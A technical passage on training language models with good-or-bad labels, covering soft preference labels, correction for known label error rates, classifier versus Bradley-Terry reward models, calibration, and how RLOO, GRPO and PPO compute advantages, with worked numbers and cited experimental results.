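Raters haven't voted on the new outputs that a policy produces during reinforcement learning, so developers can instead train several reward models and penalize outputs on which their scores disagree. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested whether such disagreement indicates poor quality. They trained two reward models with different random seeds on preferences from a third, "gold" model, whose scores they also used to measure quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 on ordinary answers, but −0.70 on answers from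 a policy that they had trained to provoke disagreement. A penalty would therefore add mostly noise at first and become useful once the policy starts producing unusual outputs. Since all the preferences came from one source, the disagreement in this experiment reflects what the reward models failed to learn.

Developers can also weight each example by how certain its label is. If the weight is |2p − 1|, with p estimated by the fraction of good votes, an output with 3 good votes out of 5 has a fifth of the influence of a unanimous one. Filtering is the extreme case, in which every weight is either 0 or 1.

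Pairwise training involves a similar choice. A soft label is the estimated share of raters who prefer answer A to answer B. Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses this share to take a weighted average of the DPO losses for a win by A and a win by B. This average is linear in the label, so training on one random vote per pair would give the same expected gradient. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a nonlinear alternative, GDPO, which multiplies the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards by 2p − 1, where p is the soft label, before computing the DPO loss. An evenly split pair then has no effect on training, whereas cDPO would pull the two implicit rewards together.

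On a dataset of plans for everyday tasks, an AI judge preferred the trained model's plans to those of Google's PaLM 2-L in 85.5% of comparisons after training with GDPO, 83.2% with DPO and 76.0% with cDPO. Yet cDPO was the most accurate of the three on average at predicting which plan the judge would prefer. The paper's explanation is that a model can match the distribution of preferences well even if its most probable output, which the software returns, has a low reward. A version of PaLM 2-L both supplied the soft labels and judged the plans, so the experiment doesn't show how GDPO handles disagreement between human raters.

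Ignoring even splits makes more sense for pairs than for single labels. An even split on a pair gives little reason to rank one answer above the other, but a single output that half the raters approve of is still better than one with 10% approval and worse than one with 90%.

*VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) used the Bayesian estimate for soft labels, with data from online posts whose comments each have a vote count. With a uniform prior, counts of 14 and 9 give a soft label of 0.6 for the first comment, and counts of 15 and 14 give 0.516. DPO would treat both as certain wins. In tests on general instructions, an automatic judge preferred the answers of a LLaMA 7B model to those of its starting model 32.7% of the time after DPO and 55.4% after training with the vote-based labels. However, a version of cDPO that assumed the same 30% error rate for every pair reached 52.1%, so most of the gain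 came from softening the labels rather than from the vote counts.

### Correcting for known error rates

When disagreement comes from error, each output has a true label L*, and developers can try to undo the mistakes. Let f be the false-good rate, the share of bad outputs that get a good label, and let m be the false-bad rate, the share of good outputs that get a bad one. The observed label L averages f on bad outputs and 1 − m on good ones:

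E[L] = f + (1 − f − m) · L*

Solving for L* gives the corrected label:

(L − f)/(1 − f − m)

With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, a good label counts as 1.29 and a bad label as −0.14. A good output is labeled good 80% of the time, so its corrected label averages 1. A bad output is labeled good 10% of the time, so its corrected label averages 0. The correction removes the bias but roughly doubles the variance of the labels.

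If the error rates are the same everywhere, though, the bias is mostly harmless. The expected reward from uncorrected labels is f + (1 − f − m) · G, where G is the share of the policy's outputs that are truly good. The baseline cancels the constant f. The factor 1 − f − m shrinks every reward difference by the same proportion, which has the same effect as a larger KL penalty. With the rates above and β = 0.1, uncorrected labels lead to the policy that clean labels would give with β = 0.14. A developer could get the same effect as the correction by lowering β.

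In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed the effect of noise without a KL penalty. They studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of REINFORCE that samples several answers per prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. In their analysis, the outcome depends only on the sign of 1 − f − m. If it is positive and the model sometimes gives good answers, the share of bad answers falls towards zero, though more slowly than with clean labels. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, bad answers come to dominate. When they trained a small model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, accuracy rose and fell as predicted.

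El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles when the KL penalty is fixed. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports an experiment in which two small models were trained on school mathematics with artificial errors. The gap in accuracy persisted even when the researchers sampled many more answers per prompt, which also suggests that noise does more than slow learning. But Rad and colleagues' prediction concerns unlimited training time, and sampling more answers at each step does not make training longer.

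El Mansouri and colleagues report that the correction helps even with constant error rates. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics with f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, using a variant of GRPO that omits the division. The model solved 69.4% of problems without the correction, 71.2% with it and 74.3% when trained on clean labels. In this variant the correction multiplies every advantage by 1.43, so the gain must come from the larger scale or from chance.

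Chance may play a large part in these results. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that the division in ordinary GRPO cancels the correction, so training with and without the correction should give nearly the same model. In one of their comparisons, those two models scored 72.8% and 76.5%, while the full method for GRPO, which also adjusts the divisor, scored 79.1%. Most of the gains they report with real reward models are smaller than the 3.7-point difference between the first two models.

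The correction matters more when error rates differ between outputs. Suppose raters approve 40% of bad answers that are long and confident, and reject 70% of good answers that are short. The expected reward is then 0.4 for a bad long answer and 0.3 for a good short one, so training favors the bad answer. Estimating separate error rates for long and short answers would fix this, but using one pair of rates for the whole dataset would not. If the rates differ only between prompts, good answers still have a higher expected reward than bad answers to the same prompt as long as 1 − f − m is positive, though prompts with noisier labels have less influence.

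Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tried the correction on UI-TARS, an agent that operates a desktop computer. After each attempt, a vision-language model judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task. The researchers estimated this judge's error rates on separate tasks for each of three operating systems. They then used PPO to train one agent for all three systems and a separate agent for each.

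| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 0.331 | 0.283 |
| Single agent, uncorrected | 0.129 | 0.383 | 0.385 |
| Single agent, corrected | 0.144 | 0.403 | 0.399 |
| Separate agents, uncorrected | 0.149 | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| Separate agents, corrected | 0.203 | 0.442 | 0.432 |

The success rate on OSWorld rose from 0.283 to 0.432 with corrected rewards and to 0.418 with uncorrected rewards, so the correction accounts for 1.4 of the 14.9 percentage points gained. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's conclusion that uncorrected rewards slightly degraded performance on OSWorld.

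On the other two benchmarks, the correction added 5.4 and 8.5 points for the separate agents. This is puzzling, because each separate agent had one constant pair of error rates, so the correction could only shift and rescale its rewards. The correction should have helped the single agent more, because that agent had three different pairs. Yet it gained only 1.4 to 2.0 points. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that shifting and rescaling make no difference in expectation, but note that the scale can still affect PPO's stability. The gains may therefore have little to do with removing bias.

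### Whether averaging erases minorities

The correction assumes that every output has a true label. That is reasonable when raters judge whether an agent saved a file, but when groups want different things, there is no true label to recover. Li and colleagues object that training on the majority label erases minority views "by construction". Using the vote fraction instead keeps those views in the data, but a policy that maximizes average approval may still neglect them.

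Suppose 60% of people approve only of answer A and the other 40% only of answer B. Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest average approval always gives A. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, the best policy gives B 12% of the time. If the reward is the majority label instead, B's share drops below 0.01%. Using the vote fraction as the reward therefore preserves some variety, but people who want B still get A most of the time, so the objection also applies to averages, though less strongly.

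Good-or-bad labels have one advantage over pairwise preferences here, because people can approve of more than one answer. Suppose 90% of each group finds a compromise, C, acceptable, though everyone prefers their own favorite. C then has the highest vote fraction of the three, and training on the labels would favor it. In a pairwise vote, A would beat C by 60 to 40. The advantage depends on how acceptable the compromise is. If only 55% of each group approved of C, A would again have the highest average approval.

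Some methods for handling differences between raters make the problem worse by giving dissenters less influence. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives each rater a quality between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the rater makes an informed judgment, following the Bradley-Terry model, instead of flipping a coin. If a rater has a quality of 0.8 and the model expects A to beat B 90% of the time, a vote for A gets a weight of 0.88 and a vote for B a weight of 0.44. The method then re-estimates the rater's quality from these weights. This is sensible when all raters are looking for the same thing, such as how well an image has survived compression. On questions of taste or values, however, a person who consistently disagrees with the majority would look careless and lose influence. Having raters judge the same pair more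 than once could distinguish dissent from carelessness, since a dissenter would answer more consistently than a careless rater.

Other methods keep the differences between raters. Liu and colleagues describe reward models that take information about the rater as an input, so the same answer can have different rewards for different people. They also describe models in which a rater's reliability varies with the type of prompt. They think the harder problem is deciding what to estimate: average approval, the approval of a subgroup, each person's own approval, or some robust combination.

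One robust way to combine the groups' ratings is to use the approval of the least satisfied group. In the example, A and B then both score zero, and C wins even with 55% approval. But this minimum is nonlinear, so a single label from a random rater no longer gives the right gradient on average. Developers would have to know each rater's group and estimate approval separately for each group, which takes more votes when a group is small.

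## Training a reward model on good-or-bad labels

Raters can label only a small share of the outputs a policy produces during reinforcement learning, so developers train a reward model on good-or-bad labels, just as they do with pairwise preferences.

### From an output to a probability

The network has the same design as a pairwise reward model and gives one number, u, for a prompt x and an output y. The function σ turns this number into p = σ(u), the predicted probability that a rater would call the output good. Statisticians call u the logit or log-odds of p, because u = log(p/(1 − p)). For a label L, which is 1 or 0, the training loss is the binary cross-entropy

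−[L · log p + (1 − L) · log(1 − p)]

If u = 1, the predicted probability of a good label is p = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31 for a good label and 1.31 for a bad one. Training on these labels is logistic regression on the reward. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same form, with r(A) − r(B) in place of u, so the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry training as logistic regression on reward differences.

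Cross-entropy pushes the score u in proportion to L − p, so a good label pushes this output's score up with a force of 0.27 and a bad label pushes it down with a force of 0.73. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down with equal force, so it doesn't push their average in either direction.

In the survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) recommend the classifier for tasks where the outcome determines the label, such as a math problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. They consider comparisons necessary for summaries and dialogue. Some developers use both. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta does this to train the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A Bradley-Terry model learns from the choices of trained annotators,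 while separate classifiers predict whether a user will press thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

Either p or u can serve as the reward. They rank outputs identically, but equal increases in p can change u by very different amounts. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to u, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.04.

### What each loss can identify

Pairwise comparisons don't determine the zero point of each prompt's rewards, because any number c(x) that depends only on the prompt can be added to those rewards and will cancel out of the Bradley-Terry formula. Collecting more comparisons between answers to the same prompt doesn't help.

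With single labels, adding c(x) to the logit u changes the predicted probability p from σ(u) to σ(u + c(x)), which changes the loss. With unlimited data, the cross-entropy is lowest when p equals the true share of good labels, and this determines u uniquely. Under the threshold model from earlier, this value is q − t.

The table shows four answers, their logits, and one set of Bradley-Terry scores that fits comparisons within each prompt equally well.

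| Prompt | Answer | Share of good labels | Logit u | Possible Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.75 |
| Easy | B | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Hard | C | 0.30 | −0.85 | 1.35 |
| Hard | D | 0.10 | −2.20 | 0 |

C has a higher Bradley-Terry score than A, although most raters reject C and nearly all accept A. A developer can use the logits to withhold answers that are probably bad or to find the prompts that the policy handles worst. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer to a Bradley-Terry model before using it for these purposes. But a single curve that converts scores to probabilities and rises with the score would still give C at least as high a probability as A.

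In practice one network scores every prompt, so the constants c(x) are not completely arbitrary, but they may still depend on irrelevant things. Nie and colleagues looked for hard prompts by selecting those with low average scores, but their preference model systematically gave longer conversations lower scores. This selection over-represented roleplay and romantic conversations fourfold. The team switched to selecting prompts whose answers varied most in score, and c(x) does not affect that variance.

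Comparisons can also fix the level if raters may reject both answers. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give this third option a reward of zero, so that

P(A chosen) = e^R(A) / (1 + e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The 1 in the denominator represents the option of rejecting both answers. If raters see only answer A, the formula becomes σ(R(A)), the good-or-bad classifier. If raters must choose one of two answers, the 1 disappears and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. Rho and Lee let the threshold vary between prompts, since people may demand more of a factual answer than of a creative one. A positive score then means that an answer is acceptable for its prompt, and comparing scores across prompts compares acceptability instead of quality on a common scale.

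Rho and Lee's experiment uses a meaningful zero to judge whether an output is acceptable. A small language model continued film reviews, and simulated raters accepted or rejected the continuations according to how positive they were. Rho and Lee trained a reward model on these decisions and used it to pick the best of several continuations for each of 1,000 prompts. With one candidate per prompt, the reward model selected 104 unacceptable continuations that it had scored above zero. With 32 candidates, that number rose to 210, because more candidates gave the model more chances to overrate one and select it. Rho and Lee then raised the passing score as the number of candidates grew, and checked for a pass after 16 candidates and again after 32. This reduced false acceptances to 63, while the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. Real raters vary more than these simulated ones,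 so their labels would define the zero point less clearly.

### Learning the prompt instead of the answer

The network can lower its cross-entropy by using anything that predicts the label, even something unrelated to the answer. Suppose half of the labels come from easy prompts, where 90% of answers are good, and half from hard prompts, where 10% are. A classifier could predict 0.9 for every easy prompt and 0.1 for every hard one without using the answers.

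| Test | Result for this classifier | Result for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Average cross-entropy | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Labels predicted correctly | 90% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Better of two answers to one prompt identified | 50% | 50% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. This classifier is strong by the first three measures but useless for reinforcement learning, because it gives all answers to a prompt the same reward. If the baseline is the prompt's average reward, every advantage is zero.

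Generous users create the same problem. If some users approve of 80% of answers and others 30%, and the conversation shows which kind of user is writing, the classifier can predict much of the label from the user's tone. Nie and colleagues found that their classifiers relied too heavily on users' mood in earlier turns. The ratio of positive to negative labels also varied between uses such as romantic roleplay and image generation, so a classifier could do well by recognizing the use. They decided against training the policy directly on the classifiers' scores and used two of the classifiers only to help select answers for fine-tuning.

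A Bradley-Terry model cannot gain from this shortcut, because anything that depends only on the prompt or the user cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. This cancellation is also why its rewards have no zero point.

Developers who have only single labels can at least test for the problem by having people label several answers to the same prompts and checking whether the classifier ranks them correctly. They can also train in two steps. First, they train a network to predict the label from the prompt and user alone. They then freeze its logit and train a second network, which also receives the answer, to output a correction to that logit. They can rank answers by this correction, and the sum of the two logits still estimates the probability of a good label.

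### Calibration and rare labels

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 are good. The classifier that ignores answers is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the outputs it scores at 0.9 are good. A calibrated classifier may therefore be unable to tell answers apart, but a developer needs calibration to set a threshold such as "show only answers with at least an 80% chance of being good". Neural classifiers are often overconfident, and a common remedy is to fit two numbers, a and b, on held-out labels and use σ(a·u + b) in place of σ(u).

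Changing the mix of labels in the training data also disturbs calibration. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier at Meta to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's message a "Love" reaction (a heart). Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so the researchers upsampled these messages to 10% of a training set of one million examples to give the classifier enough of them to learn from.

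Let Q be the share of good labels in real use and H their share in the training set. Upsampling adds a constant to every logit:

log(H/Q) − log((1 − H)/(1 − Q))

With Q = 0.001 and H = 0.10, the constant is 4.71, which multiplies the odds of a good label by 111. Subtracting 4.71 from the logit undoes the shift, so a predicted probability of 0.10 becomes 0.001, 0.50 becomes 0.009, and 0.90 becomes 0.075. Rho and Lee give the same formula for their choice model and conclude that developers should never rebalance the data. This rule is too strict for single labels, because anyone who knows Q and H can remove the bias. The correction requires that the resampling depended only on the label. If developers balance each type of conversation separately, each type has its own constant.

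The shift doesn't change the ranking of outputs. If the reward is the logit, subtracting the baseline also cancels the shift, but if the reward is the probability, the shift changes the relative sizes of the differences in reward between outputs. Han and colleagues found their classifier's calibration curves reasonable, but its average score for answers from their baseline model was 0.022, about twenty times the rate of Love reactions in use. This suggests that they didn't correct the scores.

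### How well the classifier ranks answers

The Love classifier had an AUROC of 0.85 on later conversations, but as the example of easy and hard prompts shows, a classifier can reach such a score without ranking answers to the same prompt well. Han and colleagues tested this ability separately on Anthropic's Helpful dataset, in which people chose the better of two answers. They kept one answer from each pair at random, labeled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost, and trained a classifier with cross-entropy. They also trained a Bradley-Terry model on the intact pairs, then tested how well both models identified the preferred answer in held-out pairs.

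The classifier's accuracy was only 3% lower. The gap shrank as training went on and became marginal above 100,000 samples. Learning from separate conversations is therefore possible, and more data can largely close the accuracy gap.

However, the reward model could not use the prompt alone to predict the label, because the researchers picked one answer from each pair at random, giving every prompt an even chance of a good label. In real thumbs-up data, some prompts are easier and some users are more generous, so the deficit could be larger. As with the split pairs used to test KTO, the labels also showed only whether an answer was preferred to the other one in its pair.

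Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, found that classifiers could outperform Bradley-Terry reward models. They argue that a reward model used for choosing outputs needs only to rank them correctly, not to predict the probability of each comparison. In more than 12,000 runs, they trained small reward models on numerical summaries of prompts and answers. For the classifiers, they labeled the preferred answer in each pair good and the other bad. They then used each reward model to choose the best of 500 answers, and scored the choice with the "golden" reward model that had also supplied the training preferences.

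The classifiers did better overall, most clearly when many preferences were wrong, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% were wrong. This doesn't fit easily with Meta's result, since human preferences usually contain more than 10% errors. However, Sun and colleagues used a simulated annotator and gave their classifiers both answers from every pair, whereas Meta's classifiers got only one. The evidence suggests that the two losses perform similarly for ranking, and that neither is reliably better.

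Sun and colleagues also had the simulated annotator compare answers to different prompts, which improved the reward models, especially when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality. c(x) doesn't cancel in these comparisons, so enough of them would put all prompts on one scale with a single unknown constant. Human annotators might have to decide, for example, whether a recipe is better than a poem, and it is unclear whether they could give sensible verdicts.

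### Naming the criterion

A bare good-or-bad label doesn't show why the rater chose it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) add the reason in *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), a study from NVIDIA. Each training example has a prompt, an answer, a criterion such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information", and a yes or no for whether the answer meets that criterion, which the researchers call a principle.

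The researchers found no dataset in this form, so they built one from HelpSteer3-Feedback, which contains 40,821 prompts, each with two answers. Up to three people had written a paragraph of feedback on each answer. The language model DeepSeek V3 extracted the criteria from each paragraph, quoted the supporting words and recorded whether the answer met each criterion fully, partially or not at all. The researchers discarded criteria whose quotation did not match the feedback, which removed 2.2%, and those that were only partially met, which removed 13.8%. They also excluded "helpfulness" as too general. Of the remaining verdicts, 64.6% were "yes".

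The agreement rule was much stricter. The researchers kept a criterion only if every other annotator of the same answer had mentioned a similar one. Since people use different words for the same thing, a second model converted the phrases into vectors, and two phrases counted as similar if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.8. This reduced 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those that matched. The rule checks that the annotators thought the same aspect worth mentioning, but the paper doesn't describe a similar check that their yes-or-no verdicts agreed. Three volunteers reviewed 126 of the extracted examples, and a majority of them agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases.

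Wang and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model. The scalar model, based on Llama-3.3-70B, receives the conversation and a criterion and answers "Yes" or "No" in a single token. The reward is log P(Yes) − log P(No), which is the logit u when the two probabilities add to one. The generative model, based on Qwen3-32B, writes its reasoning before giving the verdict, and its reward has the same form. It takes more than ten seconds per task, while the scalar model takes less than a tenth of a second.

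The baseline was a scalar Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences about the same prompts and answers. The researchers also trained a control on a single criterion, "helpfulness". They labeled an answer "Yes" if all three annotators had rated it mostly or perfectly helpful and "No" if all three had rated it slightly or not helpful, and excluded all other answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the better answer higher. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test correctness. Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to cover other qualities as well, such as clarity and lack of repetition.

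| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Yes-or-no, "helpfulness" only | 79.9 | 71.4 | not reported |
| Many criteria in training, "accuracy of information" in every test | 81.9 | 70.9 | not reported |
| Many criteria, chosen for each type of task | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Same, generative | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

Most of the scalar model's gain comes from using many named criteria. Switching from pairwise preferences to yes-or-no labels for helpfulness added 1.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.5 on JudgeBench, and using many criteria added another 3.7 and 4.9. The gain from switching to helpfulness labels may not be due to the format, because those labels were used only when annotators agreed unanimously.

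On JudgeBench, training on many criteria helped only when the researchers also chose a suitable criterion for each type of task. When they used "accuracy of information" for every task, the model scored 70.9, slightly below the helpfulness control. On RM-Bench, training on many criteria added 2.0 points, and choosing the criterion by task type added 1.7.

That choice gave the model information that the Bradley-Terry baseline lacked. For RM-Bench's safety questions, the researchers used "safety compliance" where the model should prefer a refusal and "compliance with prompt instructions" where it should prefer an answer, which nearly reveals the correct choice. For JudgeBench's reasoning problems they used "ethical compliance", an odd criterion for reasoning that they may have chosen because it scored well. A user who knows what matters in a task can legitimately supply such a criterion, but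 then the two methods being compared are no longer learning from the same information.

The advantage also depends on model size. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the scalar version with many criteria beat Bradley-Terry by only 1.1 points on each of the first two benchmarks. On PrincipleBench, the larger scalar model led by 2.1 points, or about ten of the 487 pairs. The generative model did worse there than the Bradley-Terry baseline, and Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason give correctness too much weight relative to other qualities.

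Scoring each answer separately prevents order bias, whatever the criterion. Generative models that compare two answers side by side can be sensitive to which comes first. One such model, RewardAnything-8B, was right on 77.1% of JudgeBench when the better answer came first and on 65.1% when it came second.

Wang and colleagues used the generative reward model to train a policy, Qwen3-32B, with GRPO. The policy's score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests judged by another language model, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. Training the same policy with the Bradley-Terry model raised it only to 47.5. This gap can't be attributed to the yes-or-no labels alone, because the generative model also received a criterion with each prompt and reasoned before scoring. A generative reward model trained on helpfulness alone would have shown how much of the policy's improvement came from the criteria.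 The generative model also took 512 node-hours to train, compared with 30 for the Bradley-Terry model.

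## Reinforcement learning with a good-or-bad reward

REINFORCE needs only a number for each output, and a good-or-bad label already is one. Training repeats a loop of four steps:

1. Sample several answers to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Label each answer 1 or 0.
3. Subtract a baseline from each label to get the answer's advantage.
4. Update the policy, making answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

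Human raters could supply the labels, but each update may need labels for hundreds of new answers, so developers usually rely on a classifier or an automatic check. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists the common checks: comparing an answer with a known solution, running generated code, and testing whether the output follows a formatting rule. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

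### Advantages within a group of answers

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) takes the baseline for each answer from the other answers to the same prompt. If the policy gives n answers with rewards R₁ to Rₙ, then

advantage of answer i = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards)/(n − 1)

The software samples the answers independently, so this baseline doesn't depend on answer i and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. GRPO subtracts the average of all n rewards, including Rᵢ, and then divides by their standard deviation:

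advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation)

Including an answer's own reward in the average only shrinks every advantage by the factor (n − 1)/n. The division matters more.

Suppose a strict rater accepts only the first of the four egg answers. The table compares the advantages from these labels with those from the earlier pairwise reward-model scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1.

| Answer | Label | RLOO, labels | GRPO, labels | Score | RLOO, scores | GRPO, scores |
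|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes, then cold water | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 3 | 2.67 | 1.26 |
| About six minutes | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.63 |
| Until it is done | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.33 | −0.63 |
| Twenty minutes | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 | −1 | −2.67 | −1.26 |

Training with labels pushes "About six minutes" down exactly as hard as "Twenty minutes", whereas training with scores pushes the first up and the second down. The scores have no meaningful zero, but this doesn't matter here because subtracting the baseline cancels any constant added to all four. The subtraction also removes the absolute information that good-or-bad labels carry and comparisons lack, so four good answers and four bad ones both produce advantages of zero.

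GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards also changes how much each prompt counts. With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the policy gives a good answer to the prompt. Mroueh shows that in large groups, a good answer's advantage is √((1 − p)/p) and a bad answer's is −√(p/(1 − p)).

| Good rate on the prompt | Advantage of a good answer | Advantage of a bad answer |
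|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.33 | −3.00 |

Training strongly reinforces rare successes on hard prompts and strongly discourages rare failures on easy ones. Without division by the reward's standard deviation, the expected update follows the gradient of p, the good rate on a prompt, so training maximizes the average good rate. With the division, the update follows ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). Raising the good rate on one prompt from 0 to 10% then counts for about three times as much as raising it on another from 45% to 55%.

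The division can also make updates very large. The only good answer in a group of 8 gets an advantage of 2.6, and the only one in a group of 64 gets 7.9. *Part I* (2025), a study of techniques for training reasoning models, found that training was more stable without the division when nearly all rewards were alike, and that the division made little difference when rewards varied more. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems, comparing division by each prompt's standard deviation, division by the whole batch's standard deviation, and no division. All three performed similarly, so the change of objective seems to matter less in practice than the formula suggests.

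### RLOO, GRPO and PPO

PPO was the standard method when *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) brought RLOO to language models. PPO trains a value network, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer to supply a baseline for every token. A developer may have to hold four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. RLOO omits the value network and treats the whole answer as one action.

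Ahmadian and colleagues argued that pretrained language models don't need PPO's extra mechanisms for handling noisy gradients. These models already concentrate their probability on a few plausible tokens, so their gradients are less noisy than in robotics or games. In their runs, PPO's limit on the size of updates took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with reference answers. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer.

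| Method | Summaries, Pythia (%) | Dialogue, Pythia (%) | Dialogue, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The PPO runs may have been poorly tuned. In the Llama dialogue experiment, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four answers. The rewards also came from pairwise reward models, so the experiment doesn't test good-or-bad labels.

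Neither PPO nor GRPO is consistently better in later comparisons, many of which use 0/1 rewards. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) trained a fact-checking agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, which reached 70.2% accuracy with GRPO and 67.7% with PPO. *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports 85.7% for PPO and 81.2% for GRPO on school mathematics, and attributes the gap to GRPO's normalization weakening an already sparse signal. On an arithmetic puzzle, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports nearly equal rewards of 0.567 for PPO and 0.575 for GRPO.

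PPO's performance may depend heavily on how well developers train the value network. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes PPO's failures on long chains of reasoning to the common practice of initializing the value network from the reward model, which biases it from the start. The paper proposes first training the value network on answers from a fixed policy. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes VAPO, a later version of PPO that includes this step and outperformed methods without a value network on long reasoning.

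RLOO and GRPO are more alike. According to Lambert, they differ in practice mainly in where they apply the KL penalty and in whether they limit updates as PPO does. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) trained a model to locate items on a screen and measured average scores of 65.7% with RLOO and 65.3% with GRPO. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that RLOO performed much better, but its RLOO runs used only fresh samples while its GRPO runs reused samples from an older policy, which could explain the gap.

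A baseline from the same prompt may matter more than the choice between these two. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) found that, on tasks that take many steps, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO outscored a 7-billion-parameter model trained with REINFORCE++, which normalizes rewards across the batch. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that GRPO, PPO and RLOO all changed the model's choices at only a small share of token positions.

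### When all the labels agree

If all the answers in a group get the same label, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing. With a good rate of p and n independent answers, this happens with probability

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

| Good rate | 4 answers | 8 answers | 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 72% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 19% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | almost 0% |

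The figures for good rates of 99%, 95% and 80% are the same as those for 1%, 5% and 20%, since only the roles of the labels change. Groups whose labels are all the same waste computation, but they don't bias RLOO, because its expected gradient is the same for every group size of two or more.

Sampling more answers per prompt makes it less likely that they all get the same reward, but with a fixed budget it also means fewer prompts. Khatri and colleagues varied the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32 while keeping the total number of answers constant, and their learning curves hardly changed.

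Another remedy is to drop groups whose responses all receive the same reward. Their reward gradient is zero, but dropping them gives the remaining groups more weight in the batch average. Khatri and colleagues found that this raised the level at which they projected performance would plateau, as did permanently removing prompts that the policy already solved at least 90% of the time. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, instead replaces these groups by sampling more prompts until the batch is full, which keeps the batch size constant but requires more sampling.

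These gains shrank when Khatri and colleagues combined the measures with their other improvements. Undoing any single choice in the final recipe mostly slowed training and barely changed the final level of performance. Three runs of the full recipe suggested an error margin of 0.02 in that level, so small differences between recipes could be due to chance.

Dropping groups whose outputs all have the same label doesn't always stabilize training. A KL penalty, or a bonus for randomness in the output, still acts on those prompts. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) excluded these groups from both terms too, which reduced the instability on hard problems but didn't eliminate it. Removing both terms worked best on those problems.

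*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) tried to prevent groups with identical rewards when training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Wider exploration reduced the rate of such groups by 17%, but about 5% of groups still had identical rewards with all of the paper's measures in place.

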